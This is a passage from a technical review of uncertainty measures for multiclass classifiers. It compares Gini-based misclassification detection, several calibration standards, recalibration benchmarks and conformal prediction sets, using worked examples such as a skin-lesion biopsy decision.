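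The likely cause is that Granese and colleagues calculated AUROC using a limited number of evenly spaced thresholds instead of every observed score. Confident predictions all have odds close to zero, where few thresholds separate them. In their own check on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of thresholds from 10 to 10,000 raised the AUROC of the Gini rule from 0.698 to 0.937 and that of the top-class probability from 0.757 to 0.939, which puts the top-class probability slightly ahead.

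The apparent gains on reviews have the same weakness. On fashion reviews, the Gini rule rejected 27.1 percent of correct labels to catch 95 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 50.1 percent for the top-class probability. The odds version, which does not measure spread, rejected only 26.3 percent. The IMDb reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so no measure of spread can improve on the top-class ranking. The same is true of an artificial two-class test, although Granese and colleagues report 0.78 for the Gini rule and 0.70 for the top-class probability there, and attribute the gap to information that the top-class score discards.

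DOCTOR also has a version for users with access to the network's internal calculations. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, then recalculates the score. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of correct labels rejected from 17.9 to 13.9 percent. The odds version improved to 13.4 percent with the same kind of shift and a higher temperature, so most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the processing rather than the spread. On the other three image collections, the Gini rule's share was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the odds version's. Granese and colleagues had no separate data for choosing the settings and reported those that worked well on average, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

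### Learning which pairs of classes to worry about

The Gini index treats every pair of classes alike, although some are much easier to confuse than others. Three of DOCTOR's five authors did not take part in its successor, but Romanelli and Piantanida did. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, give each pair of classes its own weight:

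score = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weight dᵢⱼ is zero when i and j are the same class. If every other weight is 1, the score is the Gini index.

The method computes the weights from a set of examples for which the engineer knows whether the classifier's label was right. For each pair of classes, it multiplies their two probabilities and averages the product separately over the wrong and the correct predictions. It then multiplies each average by a chosen constant and subtracts the result for correct predictions from the result for wrong ones. It sets negative weights to zero and rescales the weights to limit their overall size. A pair therefore gets a large weight if both classes tend to have substantial probabilities when the classifier is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a high weight to cats and dogs, which the network often mistook for each other. The weights are symmetric, so they do not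 distinguish a cat labeled as a dog from a dog labeled as a cat.

Weighting some pairs of classes more than others can reverse the order of A and B. With equal weights, the pairs that include the leading class contribute 0.48 to each forecast's score, and B's additional 0.14 comes entirely from pairs among its nine rivals. If A's two classes are cat and dog, and cat also leads in B, then raising only the cat-dog weight to more than 4/3 of the others gives A the higher score and makes it the more doubtful forecast. Whether it is reassuring that one class holds all the remaining probability then depends on which class it is.

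Dadalto and colleagues tested the score on two network designs and two image collections, with five training methods for each combination, for 20 cases in total. Their main measure is the share of wrong labels accepted when the threshold accepts 95 percent of the correct ones, so lower is better. The table gives percentages for the four cases with ordinary cross-entropy training. "Tuned" means they used held-out examples to choose a temperature and a pixel shift for each score. The untuned figures for the Gini index and the learned weights come from a separate calibration test, apparently on the same networks.

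| Network and data | Top-class, untuned | Gini, untuned | Learned, untuned | Top-class, tuned | Gini, tuned | Learned, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 24.3 | 26.2 | 19.4 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 34.9 | 32.7 |

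After tuning, the learned weights were best or joint best in all four cases. Across all 20 cases, they were best alone in 11 and tied with the Gini index in 3. The Gini index beat the tuned top-class probability in 16. The four exceptions all involved logit normalization, a training method that keeps networks from becoming more confident simply by enlarging their logits. This is better evidence for spread than the original DOCTOR experiments, because the top-class probability received the same kind of tuning.

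The untuned results are much closer. The Gini index was ahead of the top-class probability by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points, while the top-class figures had standard deviations of 2.0 to 4.8 points. The learned weights did slightly worse than the plain Gini index in all four cases. Dadalto and colleagues also report that the methods had similar AUROCs. The advantage of the learned weights appeared mostly at thresholds that accept nearly all correct labels.

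On ImageNet, the learned weights initially appeared far better than the Gini index, accepting 51.7 percent of wrong labels against 76.0 percent. But the network was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41. After temperature scaling, the Gini index's rate fell to 55.4 percent and the learned weights' rate rose slightly to 53.0 percent, so most of the gap had come from miscalibration that a single temperature could correct.

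Learned weights can remain useful under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those the classifier was trained on. Dadalto and colleagues learned the weights from clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to heavily distorted ones. With a DenseNet and a tenth of the test images used for learning, replacing the Gini index with the learned weights raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73 for images with altered contrast and from 0.76 to 0.79 for fog. AUROC was unchanged for brightness and fell from 0.70 to 0.69 for one type of random noise. The main practical drawback is that learning the weights requires hundreds or a few thousand labeled examples, including enough mistakes to learn from.

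### Scores based on the lead

Other researchers have built scores that treat a large lead as reassuring. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) defines the certainty between the leading class and a rival as the gap between their probabilities, and the doubt as 1 divided by that gap. In A, the main rival has a certainty of 0.2 and a doubt of 5, while each of the other eight has a certainty of 0.6 and a doubt of 1.67. In B, each of the nine rivals has a certainty of 0.56 and a doubt of 1.8.

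Berenbeim and colleagues see no intrinsic reason to prefer an uneven division of the remainder. The training penalty they propose favors an even one. The penalty falls as the product of all the gaps rises. When the top-class probability is fixed, the sum of the gaps is also fixed, so their product is largest when they are equal. The product is 0.0034 for A and 0.0050 for B. They propose the scores but report no experiments.

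Van Daalen and colleagues wanted a score that combines the leader's advantage with the effect of every other class. They start by dividing each probability by the largest one and adding up the results. Since the probabilities sum to 1, this total is simply 1/p₁, which is the same for A and B. To separate such forecasts, they multiply it by p₂/p₁, which is close to 1 when the second class is close behind. Dividing by the number of classes, n, and subtracting from 1 gives Multinomial Classification Certainty:

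certainty = 1 − p₂ / (n p₁²)

For the leading class, this value ranges from 0 when all classes are equally probable to 1 when one class has all the probability. It is 0.89 for A and 0.99 for B.

Once simplified, the score depends only on the top two probabilities and the number of classes, although Van Daalen and colleagues say that it includes the effects of every probability. The vectors (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15) both score 0.53, despite their different remaining probabilities. The score always ranks predictions with the same top-class probability in the same order as the margin does, but the two rankings can differ when the top-class probabilities differ. For example, (0.5, 0.49, 0.01, 0) and (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) have the same margin, but the first scores 0.51 and the second scores 0.08.

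The score depends heavily on the number of classes, n. Two classes tied at 0.5 score 0 in a two-class problem, 0.5 with four classes and 0.98 with a hundred, although the two leading classes are equally likely in each case. A score of 0.98 therefore does not guarantee that the label is probably right. Van Daalen and colleagues regard the effect of n as reasonable because a classifier with more classes has ruled out more alternatives. This is close to the reasoning behind entropy, which they reject. Within one classifier n is constant and does not affect the ranking, so the problem arises when a user compares different classifiers or applies the same threshold to all of them.

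One proposed use of the score is finding borders in medical images. Van Daalen and colleagues applied it to each pixel of a CT scan that a model had divided into muscle, fat and other tissue. Judged by eye on a single scan, low certainty traced the borders between tissues more cleanly than high entropy did. A score based on the top two classes suits this task well because, at a border, two tissues are usually almost equally probable.

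Van Daalen and colleagues also compared their score with entropy on five datasets (Iris, Autism, Asia, Diabetes and Mushroom). For each dataset, they trained a Bayesian network, which represents the dependencies between variables as a graph, then grouped the predictions by score and plotted each group's accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the new score. When they used entropy instead, accuracy stayed fairly stable up to an entropy of about 0.5 and then dropped sharply. They conclude that their score is better at separating easy cases from hard ones.

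The experiment cannot support that conclusion for problems with many classes. Entropy never exceeded 0.7 in any prediction, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693. All the datasets except Iris are ordinarily two-class problems, in which entropy and the new score must rank predictions identically. The two plots differ because the scores space the same predictions differently:

| Top-class probability, two classes | Entropy | Multinomial Classification Certainty |
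|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

In a two-class model, a top-class probability between 0.5 and 0.8 gives an entropy between 0.50 and 0.69. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore show accuracy falling from 80 to 50 percent as entropy rose across that narrow range, much like the drop in van Daalen and colleagues' plot. Some groups of predictions were also tiny, including one on the Asia dataset that held a single correct prediction and so appeared as 100 percent accuracy. The researchers leave extensive validation to future work. A useful test would need forecasts like A and B, which have the same top-class probability but divide the rest differently among the other classes.

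## The view that every class probability must be right

Entropy and the margin do not show which class is second most likely, although the right action can depend on it. Many researchers therefore hold that a forecast should be trusted only if all its probabilities are right, including the small ones.

Suppose the ten classes are kinds of skin lesion. A harmless mole has the top probability of 0.6 in both forecasts. Melanoma, a dangerous cancer, is the rival in A and one of the nine rivals in B. The other eight classes are harmless. A doctor can take a biopsy or leave the lesion alone. Missing a melanoma has a loss of 20, a needless biopsy has a loss of 1, and the other outcomes have no loss. If p is the probability of melanoma, the expected loss is 20p for leaving the lesion alone and 1 − p for a biopsy, so a biopsy is better when p is above 1/21, or about 0.048.

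| Forecast | Probability of melanoma | Expected cost of leaving | Expected cost of a biopsy | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 8.00 | 0.60 | Biopsy |
| B | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Leave |
| A, with a wart as the rival | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Leave |

B is a less alarming forecast than A, even though its entropy is more than twice as high. The forecast in the last row has exactly the same spread as the one in the first, but the doctor should take the opposite action. The doctor therefore can't decide what to do from any measure of spread that ignores which class is which.

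The small probabilities also have to be accurate. If 6 percent of the patients with forecast B have melanoma, instead of 4.4 percent, the average loss is 1.20 for leaving the lesion and 0.94 for a biopsy, so the doctor is wrong to leave it. The 0.6 for a mole could still be exactly right. Top-versus-All would not correct this error, because it adjusts only the top-class probability.

### Three standards of calibration

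Confidence calibration concerns only the top class. Classwise calibration applies the same test to each class separately: among inputs that receive probability v for class k, a share v must belong to class k. Full-vector calibration requires that among inputs with the same vector, the true classes occur in exactly those proportions. With Y for the true class and q for a particular vector, the two stricter conditions are

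Classwise: P(Y = k, given pₖ = v) = v, for every class k and value v

Full-vector: P(Y = k, given p = q) = qₖ, for every class k and vector q

With two classes, all three standards are equivalent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give two three-class examples in which they are not. The classes in those examples are unnamed, so the tables below use the class names from their self-driving car example. In the simpler example, the classifier gives only two different forecasts, each for half of the inputs.

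| Forecast (no creature, person, animal) | True frequencies | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 70% |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 50% |

The top-class probability is always 0.6 and the predicted labels are right 60 percent of the time, so confidence calibration is perfect. But classwise calibration fails for every class. When the predicted probability of a person is 0.1, a person is present 20 percent of the time, and when the predicted probability of an animal is zero, an animal is present 20 percent of the time.

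In the other example, the classifier makes six forecasts equally often.

Each cell below gives the predicted probability of a class, followed by its true frequency.

| Leading class | No creature | Person | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.1, true 0.2 | 0.3, true 0.2 | 0.6, true 0.6 |
| Animal | 0.3, true 0.2 | 0.1, true 0.2 | 0.6, true 0.6 |
| Person | 0.1, true 0 | 0.6, true 0.7 | 0.3, true 0.3 |
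| Person | 0.3, true 0.4 | 0.6, true 0.5 | 0.1, true 0.1 |
| No creature | 0.6, true 0.7 | 0.1, true 0 | 0.3, true 0.3 |
| No creature | 0.6, true 0.5 | 0.3, true 0.4 | 0.1, true 0.1 |

This classifier has both confidence and classwise calibration, but none of its six vectors is right. Two of them give "person" a probability of 0.1. The true frequency is 0.2 when "animal" is the top class and zero when "no creature" is, which averages to 0.1. A car that brakes whenever the predicted chance of a person exceeds 15 percent would brake in neither case, although it should when "animal" is the top class.

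Full-vector calibration implies the other two standards, but classwise calibration does not always imply confidence calibration. It does for top-class probabilities above 0.5, since a class with more than half of the probability always ranks first. A class with a probability of 0.4 can rank first in one forecast and second in another. If the two cases are equally common, and the class is correct 45 percent of the time when it ranks first and 35 percent when it ranks second, it is correct 40 percent of the time overall. The forecasts are then classwise calibrated at 0.4 but not confidence calibrated.

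The biopsy decision depends on the forecast only through the probability of melanoma, so classwise calibration is enough to make the doctor's expected costs right on average, and the strictest standard is unnecessary. Classwise calibration is no longer enough if another of the ten classes is a milder cancer that costs 5 to miss. If r is the probability of that cancer, a biopsy is the better choice when 21p + 6r exceeds 1. Classwise calibration applies to p and r separately, so the probabilities can still be wrong on average among patients who share a particular combination of the two.

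### Why full-vector calibration is hard to test

The definition compares inputs that receive the same vector, but a neural network's probabilities vary continuously, so hardly any two inputs receive the same one. Similar vectors can be grouped into bins, as ECE does with top-class probabilities, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes. With ten classes, dividing each probability into ten intervals gives ten billion bins. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, describe this growth as the central difficulty of calibration with many classes.

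Most of these bins are impossible, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Bairaktari and Nguyen show that rounding every entry down to a multiple of 1/m leaves at most (m + K)! / (m! K!) bins, which is still a very large number:

| Classes | Upper limit, steps of 0.1 | Upper limit, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 176,851 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 47 trillion |
| 100 | 47 trillion | 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

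For a fixed step, this limit grows as a power of K, not exponentially. But steps of 0.1 are too coarse for the biopsy decision because they round B's melanoma probability down to zero. The typical probability gets smaller with more classes, so the steps should shrink too. If they shrink in proportion to 1/K, the growth is exponential again, at roughly 4ᴷ for steps of 1/K.

A classifier may produce only a few of the possible probability vectors. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, explain that the data needed to check it grow with the number of different vectors it produces. A classifier that gives every input the same vector is easy to check but useless. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, add that without further assumptions nobody can reliably estimate the average calibration error, even with two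 classes. Assuming that the true frequencies change smoothly with the forecast makes an estimate possible, but the data needed still grow exponentially with the number of classes.

Using fewer, larger bins hides errors because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the measured error never exceeds the true error and is often smaller. In small samples, chance can make the estimate too high, as it almost always did for the perfectly calibrated models they simulated.

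They also suggest merging classes. If a classifier has full-vector calibration, it stays calibrated when the probabilities within groups of classes are added together, so a failure after merging proves a failure before it. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups. The forecasts of LeNet, a small older network, were consistent with good calibration, while those of two deeper networks were less so. Passing such a test proves little about the original ten classes, but merging can give exactly the right test if a user knows which distinction matters. For the doctor, the groups would be melanoma and everything else.

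Bairaktari and Nguyen keep the bins but change how their errors are combined. For each bin and class, they multiply the gap between predicted and actual frequency by the share of inputs in the bin. Adding all these products gives the full-vector version of ECE, and taking only the largest gives the most lenient measure. For the measures in between, they raise each product to a chosen power above 1, add the results and take the corresponding root. Their algorithm can then recalibrate any classifier with an amount of data that barely depends on the number of classes. For an error of 0.01, the main term in their formula for the data needed is 10,000 examples with the largest product and 400 million with a power of 2. This term grows without limit as the power approaches 1.

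The saving comes from giving little weight to rare forecasts. A bin with less than 1 percent of the inputs cannot have a product above 0.01, however wrong its probabilities are. If fewer than 1 percent of patients received forecast B, all of those patients could have melanoma and the most lenient measure could still be below 0.01.

### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues start from the decisions people make with a forecast. A doctor who trusts the probabilities can calculate the expected loss for each action, choose the action with the lowest expected loss, and predict the average loss over many patients. A classifier has decision calibration for a set of loss functions if such predictions are correct on average, both for the decision rule that is best under a user's own loss function and for the rules that are best under any other in the set.

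Users then have two guarantees. The average cost they calculate in advance is the one they will actually face, and they could not do better by acting as if they had some other costs in the set. Each of the three standards of calibration turns out to be decision calibration for a particular set of decisions:

| Standard | Decisions for which it gives both guarantees |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Giving a label or declining at a fixed cost, as in Chow's rule |
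| Classwise | Answering yes or no about a single class, or declining |
| Full-vector | Every possible decision |

The last row includes decisions with a very large number of possible actions, such as a different treatment for each combination of diseases. Real users usually choose among a few, so Zhao and colleagues require the guarantees only for decisions with up to a fixed number of actions, but for every possible loss function.

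This restriction makes the problem much smaller. The doctor's threshold of 1/21 divides all forecasts into those that lead to a biopsy and those that do not. The doctor's predicted costs are right on average if, on each side, the average predicted probability of melanoma equals the share of patients who have it. Any decision among n actions likewise divides the forecasts into at most n regions with flat boundaries, because expected costs are weighted sums of the probabilities. Decision calibration requires that, for every such division,

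Σₐ ‖ E[(p − y) · 1(action = a)] ‖ = 0

Here y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The indicator 1(action = a) is 1 for forecasts that lead to action a and 0 otherwise. Each term is the average gap between forecast and outcome in one region, multiplied by the region's share of the inputs. The data needed to estimate the worst case grows only polynomially with the number of classes and actions.

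The recalibration algorithm searches for the division with the largest total gap. It then adds each region's average gap to all the forecasts in that region and searches again, until no large gap remains. Each correction reduces the squared error of the forecasts, so a classifier cannot pass by giving uninformative probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven classes, including melanoma. Their network was about 90 percent accurate. They imagined a hospital that decides whether to treat each lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for unnecessary treatment. Before recalibration, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the losses expected from the network's probabilities, but after recalibration the two almost matched.

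They also generated 500 random cost tables with three possible actions. Recalibration reduced both the average and the worst gap between predicted and actual cost more than temperature scaling or Dirichlet calibration did, and about five rounds were enough. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, but actual costs fell only slightly, so hospitals would mostly gain more accurate cost predictions. Random costs are a limited test of medical use, where one rare disease may account for most of the harm.

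The method still reduced the gap on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using 40,000 images for recalibration. The improvement was smaller than with fewer classes, and the method needed more rounds and overfitted more easily.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the guarantees hold on average over a population, not for each patient. Hegazy and colleagues point out that the time needed to find the worst division can grow exponentially with the number of classes, even for two actions. The experiments used an approximate search with soft boundaries, which may miss the worst case.

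### Utility calibration

Hegazy and colleagues make a more modest demand. They start with a single user, whose utility function u gives a number between −1 and 1 for how well things turn out, given the forecast and the true class. For each input, the user can calculate an expected utility, v, from the probabilities. The classifier has utility calibration if inputs with similar expected utilities turn out as well, on average, as expected. The error is

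UC = max over intervals I of | E[(u − v) · 1(v in I)] |

A tester measures it by sorting the inputs by v and finding the interval with the largest total difference between actual and expected utility. Since v is a single number however many classes there are, the tester doesn't need to bin whole vectors. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and does not depend on the number of classes.

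For the doctor, the expected loss of the better action is 0.60 under A and 0.89 under B. A is more alarming, but its expected loss is lower because the biopsy removes the risk of missing a melanoma. Utility calibration, with losses divided by 20 and counted as negative, would check whether patients with an expected loss near 0.89 have about that loss on average. It does not guarantee that the doctor has chosen the best action. Hegazy and colleagues prove only a limited guarantee of that kind. If a user makes a yes-or-no choice by comparing v with a threshold, no order-preserving recalculation of v can reduce the expected loss by more than twice the error.

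A classifier with many users needs a small error for all of their utility functions. A tester can check each function on a short list. For an unlimited family, such as every way of assigning a value to each true class, finding the function with the largest error is too slow. Hegazy and colleagues instead draw 1,500 functions at random and plot the distribution of their errors. A user can still check a particular function directly.

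They tried the approach on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a widely used type of image network. Their recalibration method, patching, repeatedly finds the worst interval and corrects the forecasts in it. The utility error in the table is the largest error over a list of functions that covers each class separately and the chance that the true class is among the top 1, 2, 3 or more. The results are averages over ten random splits of the data, and lower is better.

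| Recalibration | Brier score | Top-class calibration error | Largest utility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Patching has the lowest utility error, as expected, because it minimizes that measure. It also has the lowest top-class error. Dirichlet calibration has the best Brier score, but Zhao and colleagues found that it failed badly on the same 1,000 classes, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the network or how engineers fit it.

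Vector scaling reduced the largest utility error more than temperature scaling did, but it had a higher top-class error. Among the recalibration methods, it did best on random functions that reward ranking the true class highly and worst on those that assign a fixed value to each class. A user like the doctor, for whom the harm from a wrong decision depends on which disease is present, would therefore choose a different method from someone running a search engine.

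### Local calibration

A model with full-vector calibration can still make dangerous errors, because calibration groups inputs only by their forecasts. Suppose 1,000 patients with blurred photographs and 1,000 with sharp ones all receive forecast B. Melanoma is present in 8 percent of the first group and 0.9 percent of the second, which averages to the predicted 4.4 percent. The doctor leaves every lesion alone, although all those in the blurred photographs need a biopsy.

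Local calibration compares each forecast with the outcomes of similar inputs. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) estimates the class frequencies around an input by averaging the true labels of other inputs, giving nearer inputs more weight. A classifier is locally calibrated if the total difference across classes between each forecast and this local estimate is within a chosen tolerance. Nearness is normally measured in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it calculates for an input just before the logits. Under standard assumptions, a locally calibrated classifier is also close to full-vector calibration when the amount of data is very large.

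Their method, LoCal Nets, trains two small additional networks. One produces a new, shorter representation of each input, and the other produces new logits. Training reduces the Jensen–Shannon distance between each forecast and its local estimate. This distance uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far two vectors are from their average, and it takes every class into account. The distance between A and B is 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.83, although their top-class probabilities are identical. Another part of the training objective draws similar inputs of the same class together, which makes the local estimates more reliable. After training, the network does not need to look up neighboring examples.

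Barbera and colleagues tested LoCal Nets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, a set of medical images, with five runs on each. LoCal Nets had the lowest average local error on all three. On TissueMNIST, for example, their error was 0.0144, compared with 0.0165 for the next best method. Their results for the worst neighborhood were less impressive. They clearly led on CIFAR-10, but tied with a much simpler method on CIFAR-100, at 0.70, and scored 0.73 on TissueMNIST, behind a related method at 0.69. Some inputs therefore still received very misleading forecasts.

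Dirichlet calibration did best overall on ordinary calibration measures, though LoCal Nets had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100. LoCal Nets also raised accuracy, from 67.0 to 68.8 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 60.3 to 63.0 percent on TissueMNIST. Methods that only adjust the final probabilities cannot use the internal representation in this way. But local calibration depends on how the engineer defines a neighborhood. One that is too small contains too few examples for a reliable estimate, and one that is too large mixes unlike cases, such as the blurred and sharp photographs.

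### Correcting every class or using one temperature

Most engineers use simpler methods, which adjust the probabilities without considering particular decisions or neighborhoods. They usually choose between one temperature for all classes and a separate correction for each class. *CalArena*, the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison. Recalibration cannot add information about the input, so a lower Brier score must come from better calibration. The structured methods in the table are vector and matrix scaling with Berta and colleagues' penalties against overfitting.

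| Method | Parameters for K classes | Tabular data, 520 experiments | Images, 20 experiments | ImageNet, 8 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.41 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 3 | 0.42 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 0.50 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Structured vector scaling | 2K | 0.52 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | −0.04 | −10.12 | Not run |
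| Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 0.36 | 0.06 | Not run |
| Structured matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 0.63 | 5.17 | Not run |

The figures are average reductions in the Brier score, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. On the 20 image experiments, a single temperature gave about four-fifths of the best method's improvement. Correcting every class added the rest, but only with suitable penalties, since ordinary matrix scaling made the forecasts much worse. On another 84 experiments with more advanced models for tabular data, no method improved the score by more than 0.03.

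The advantage of correcting every class disappeared on ImageNet. Ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the original forecast, its temperature-scaled version and a forecast that gives every class the same probability, performed best in nearly every comparison. Structured vector scaling performed about as well as a single temperature, despite having 2,000 parameters. Berta and colleagues left out the matrix methods because fitting their roughly one million parameters was too slow.

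Correcting each class independently can greatly reduce accuracy when there are many classes. One version of histogram binning, which used ten bins per class with the same number of images in each, reduced accuracy on ImageNet by 74 percentage points. Only about one image in a thousand belongs to any given class, and the top bin holds a tenth of all the images, so at most about 1 percent of the images in that bin can belong to the class. A label that the network gave a probability of 0.95 therefore ends up close to 0.01, probably tied with many other labels.

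*Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2025) argues that recalibration should never change the order of the classes. In its experiments on CIFAR-100, vector scaling and isotonic regression lowered accuracy, especially with little calibration data. Most of the labels that changed had a top-class probability below 0.7, which would include both A and B. However, structured matrix scaling can also reorder classes, and in *CalArena* it raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points on the 20 image experiments. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from overfitting rather than from reordering itself.

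Zhang and colleagues' own method sorts the logits from lowest to highest, then multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant. Neither the weights nor the constants may decrease from one logit to the next. Zhang and colleagues say this guarantees that the order stays the same, but their proof overlooks negative logits. With weights of 1 and 3 and no added constants, logits of −2 and −1 become −2 and −3, so their order reverses. The predicted label does not change as long as the highest logit is positive.

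They report better calibration than existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But their weights apply to ranks, not classes, so melanoma ranked second gets the same correction as a wart ranked second. The method therefore cannot correct a network that consistently underestimates the probability of melanoma in particular.

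## The view that a classifier should report a set of classes

Getting every probability right takes a great deal of data when there are many classes. Some researchers therefore propose that a classifier report a set of classes, large enough to include the true class at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 percent. This rate can hold even if the probabilities are wrong. The size of the set indicates how uncertain the classifier is. With one common method, forecast A becomes a set of two classes and forecast B a set of eight.

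### Conformal prediction

The standard way to build such sets is conformal prediction, which works with any trained classifier. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the basic version. The engineer keeps some labeled examples out of training to use for calibration, and scores each one by how badly its true class fits. The score is usually 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to that class.

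Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration examples and wants 90 percent coverage. Coverage here means the share of sets that include the true class, whereas in selective classification it means the share of predictions kept. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. Since a class's score is one minus its probability, a threshold of 0.7 includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

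With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(true class is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are tied. The only condition is that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same population meet this condition.

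The proof adds the score of the new input's true class, which is still unknown, to the existing scores, making 100 in all. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true class is in the set exactly when its score is among the lowest 90, which has probability 90/100.

This argument holds regardless of the classifier's quality. If the scores were noise, each set would be a random collection of classes, just large enough to include the true one 90 percent of the time. Huang (2026) therefore warns in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that poor models, such as very small ones, tend to produce uninformative sets. The argument does assume exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, for example if a hospital uses a threshold calibrated on another hospital's patients.

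### Adaptive sets

The basic method applies the same probability threshold to every input. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, object that this often gives too little coverage on hard inputs. In a ten-class simulation, they gave the method the exact probabilities, and its coverage in the region of inputs where it was lowest was still significantly below the 90 percent target.

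Their alternative starts from an ideal classifier whose probabilities are exact. Adding classes from most to least probable until their total reached 0.9 would then give the smallest set with 90 percent coverage for a given input. For the vector (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the set would contain the second class and then the first.

A real classifier's probabilities are not exact, so the adaptive method calibrates the total. Each calibration example's score is the sum of the probabilities from the top of the list down to and including its true class. For example, if forecast B's true class is fifth on its list, the score is 0.6 + 4 × 0.0444 = 0.78. The engineer replaces 0.9 with the usual quantile of these scores. An overconfident network needs a total higher than 0.9 because its true classes are further down the list than its probabilities imply.

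Suppose the calibrated total is 0.9. Forecast A reaches it with two classes. Forecast B needs eight, because its leading class falls 0.3 short and seven of the other nine classes are needed to make up the difference. Both sets slightly exceed 0.9, and Romano and colleagues correct for this by sometimes dropping the last class at random. Their method would drop it a quarter of the time for each forecast, so the average set sizes would be 1.75 and 7.75.

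### Long tails

Set size becomes very sensitive to small probabilities when there are many classes. If 999 other classes split B's remaining 0.4 evenly, each has a probability of about 0.0004, and the set needs 751 classes to reach 0.9. A network cannot estimate such small values reliably, so the order in which the other classes enter the set is close to arbitrary.

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) introduced a regularized version that discourages long sets. It adds a penalty to the score for each class beyond a chosen position on the list:

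score of the kth class = p₁ + … + pₖ + λ × max(k − k₀, 0)

Here p₁ is the largest probability, λ is the penalty per class and k₀ is the number of classes exempt from it. With a penalty of 0.01 for each class after the fifth, the thousand-class version of B reaches 0.9 at its 34th class. The penalty also raises the calibration scores, so the threshold may rise too, but the coverage guarantee still holds because it applies to any score.

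The table compares these rules with the effective number of classes, exp(entropy). The thresholds are illustrative, since in practice they would be calibrated separately for each method.

| Rule | A | B, 10 classes | B, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class with probability of at least 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every class with probability of at least 0.03 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Add classes until the total reaches 0.9 | 2 | 8 | 751 |
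| The same, with the penalty | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| Effective number of classes | 1.96 | 4.72 | 31 |

Set size therefore measures spread differently under different methods and thresholds. The basic method can make either forecast look more certain, depending on its threshold. The adaptive method, like entropy, ranks A as more certain, but it exaggerates the difference when there are many classes.

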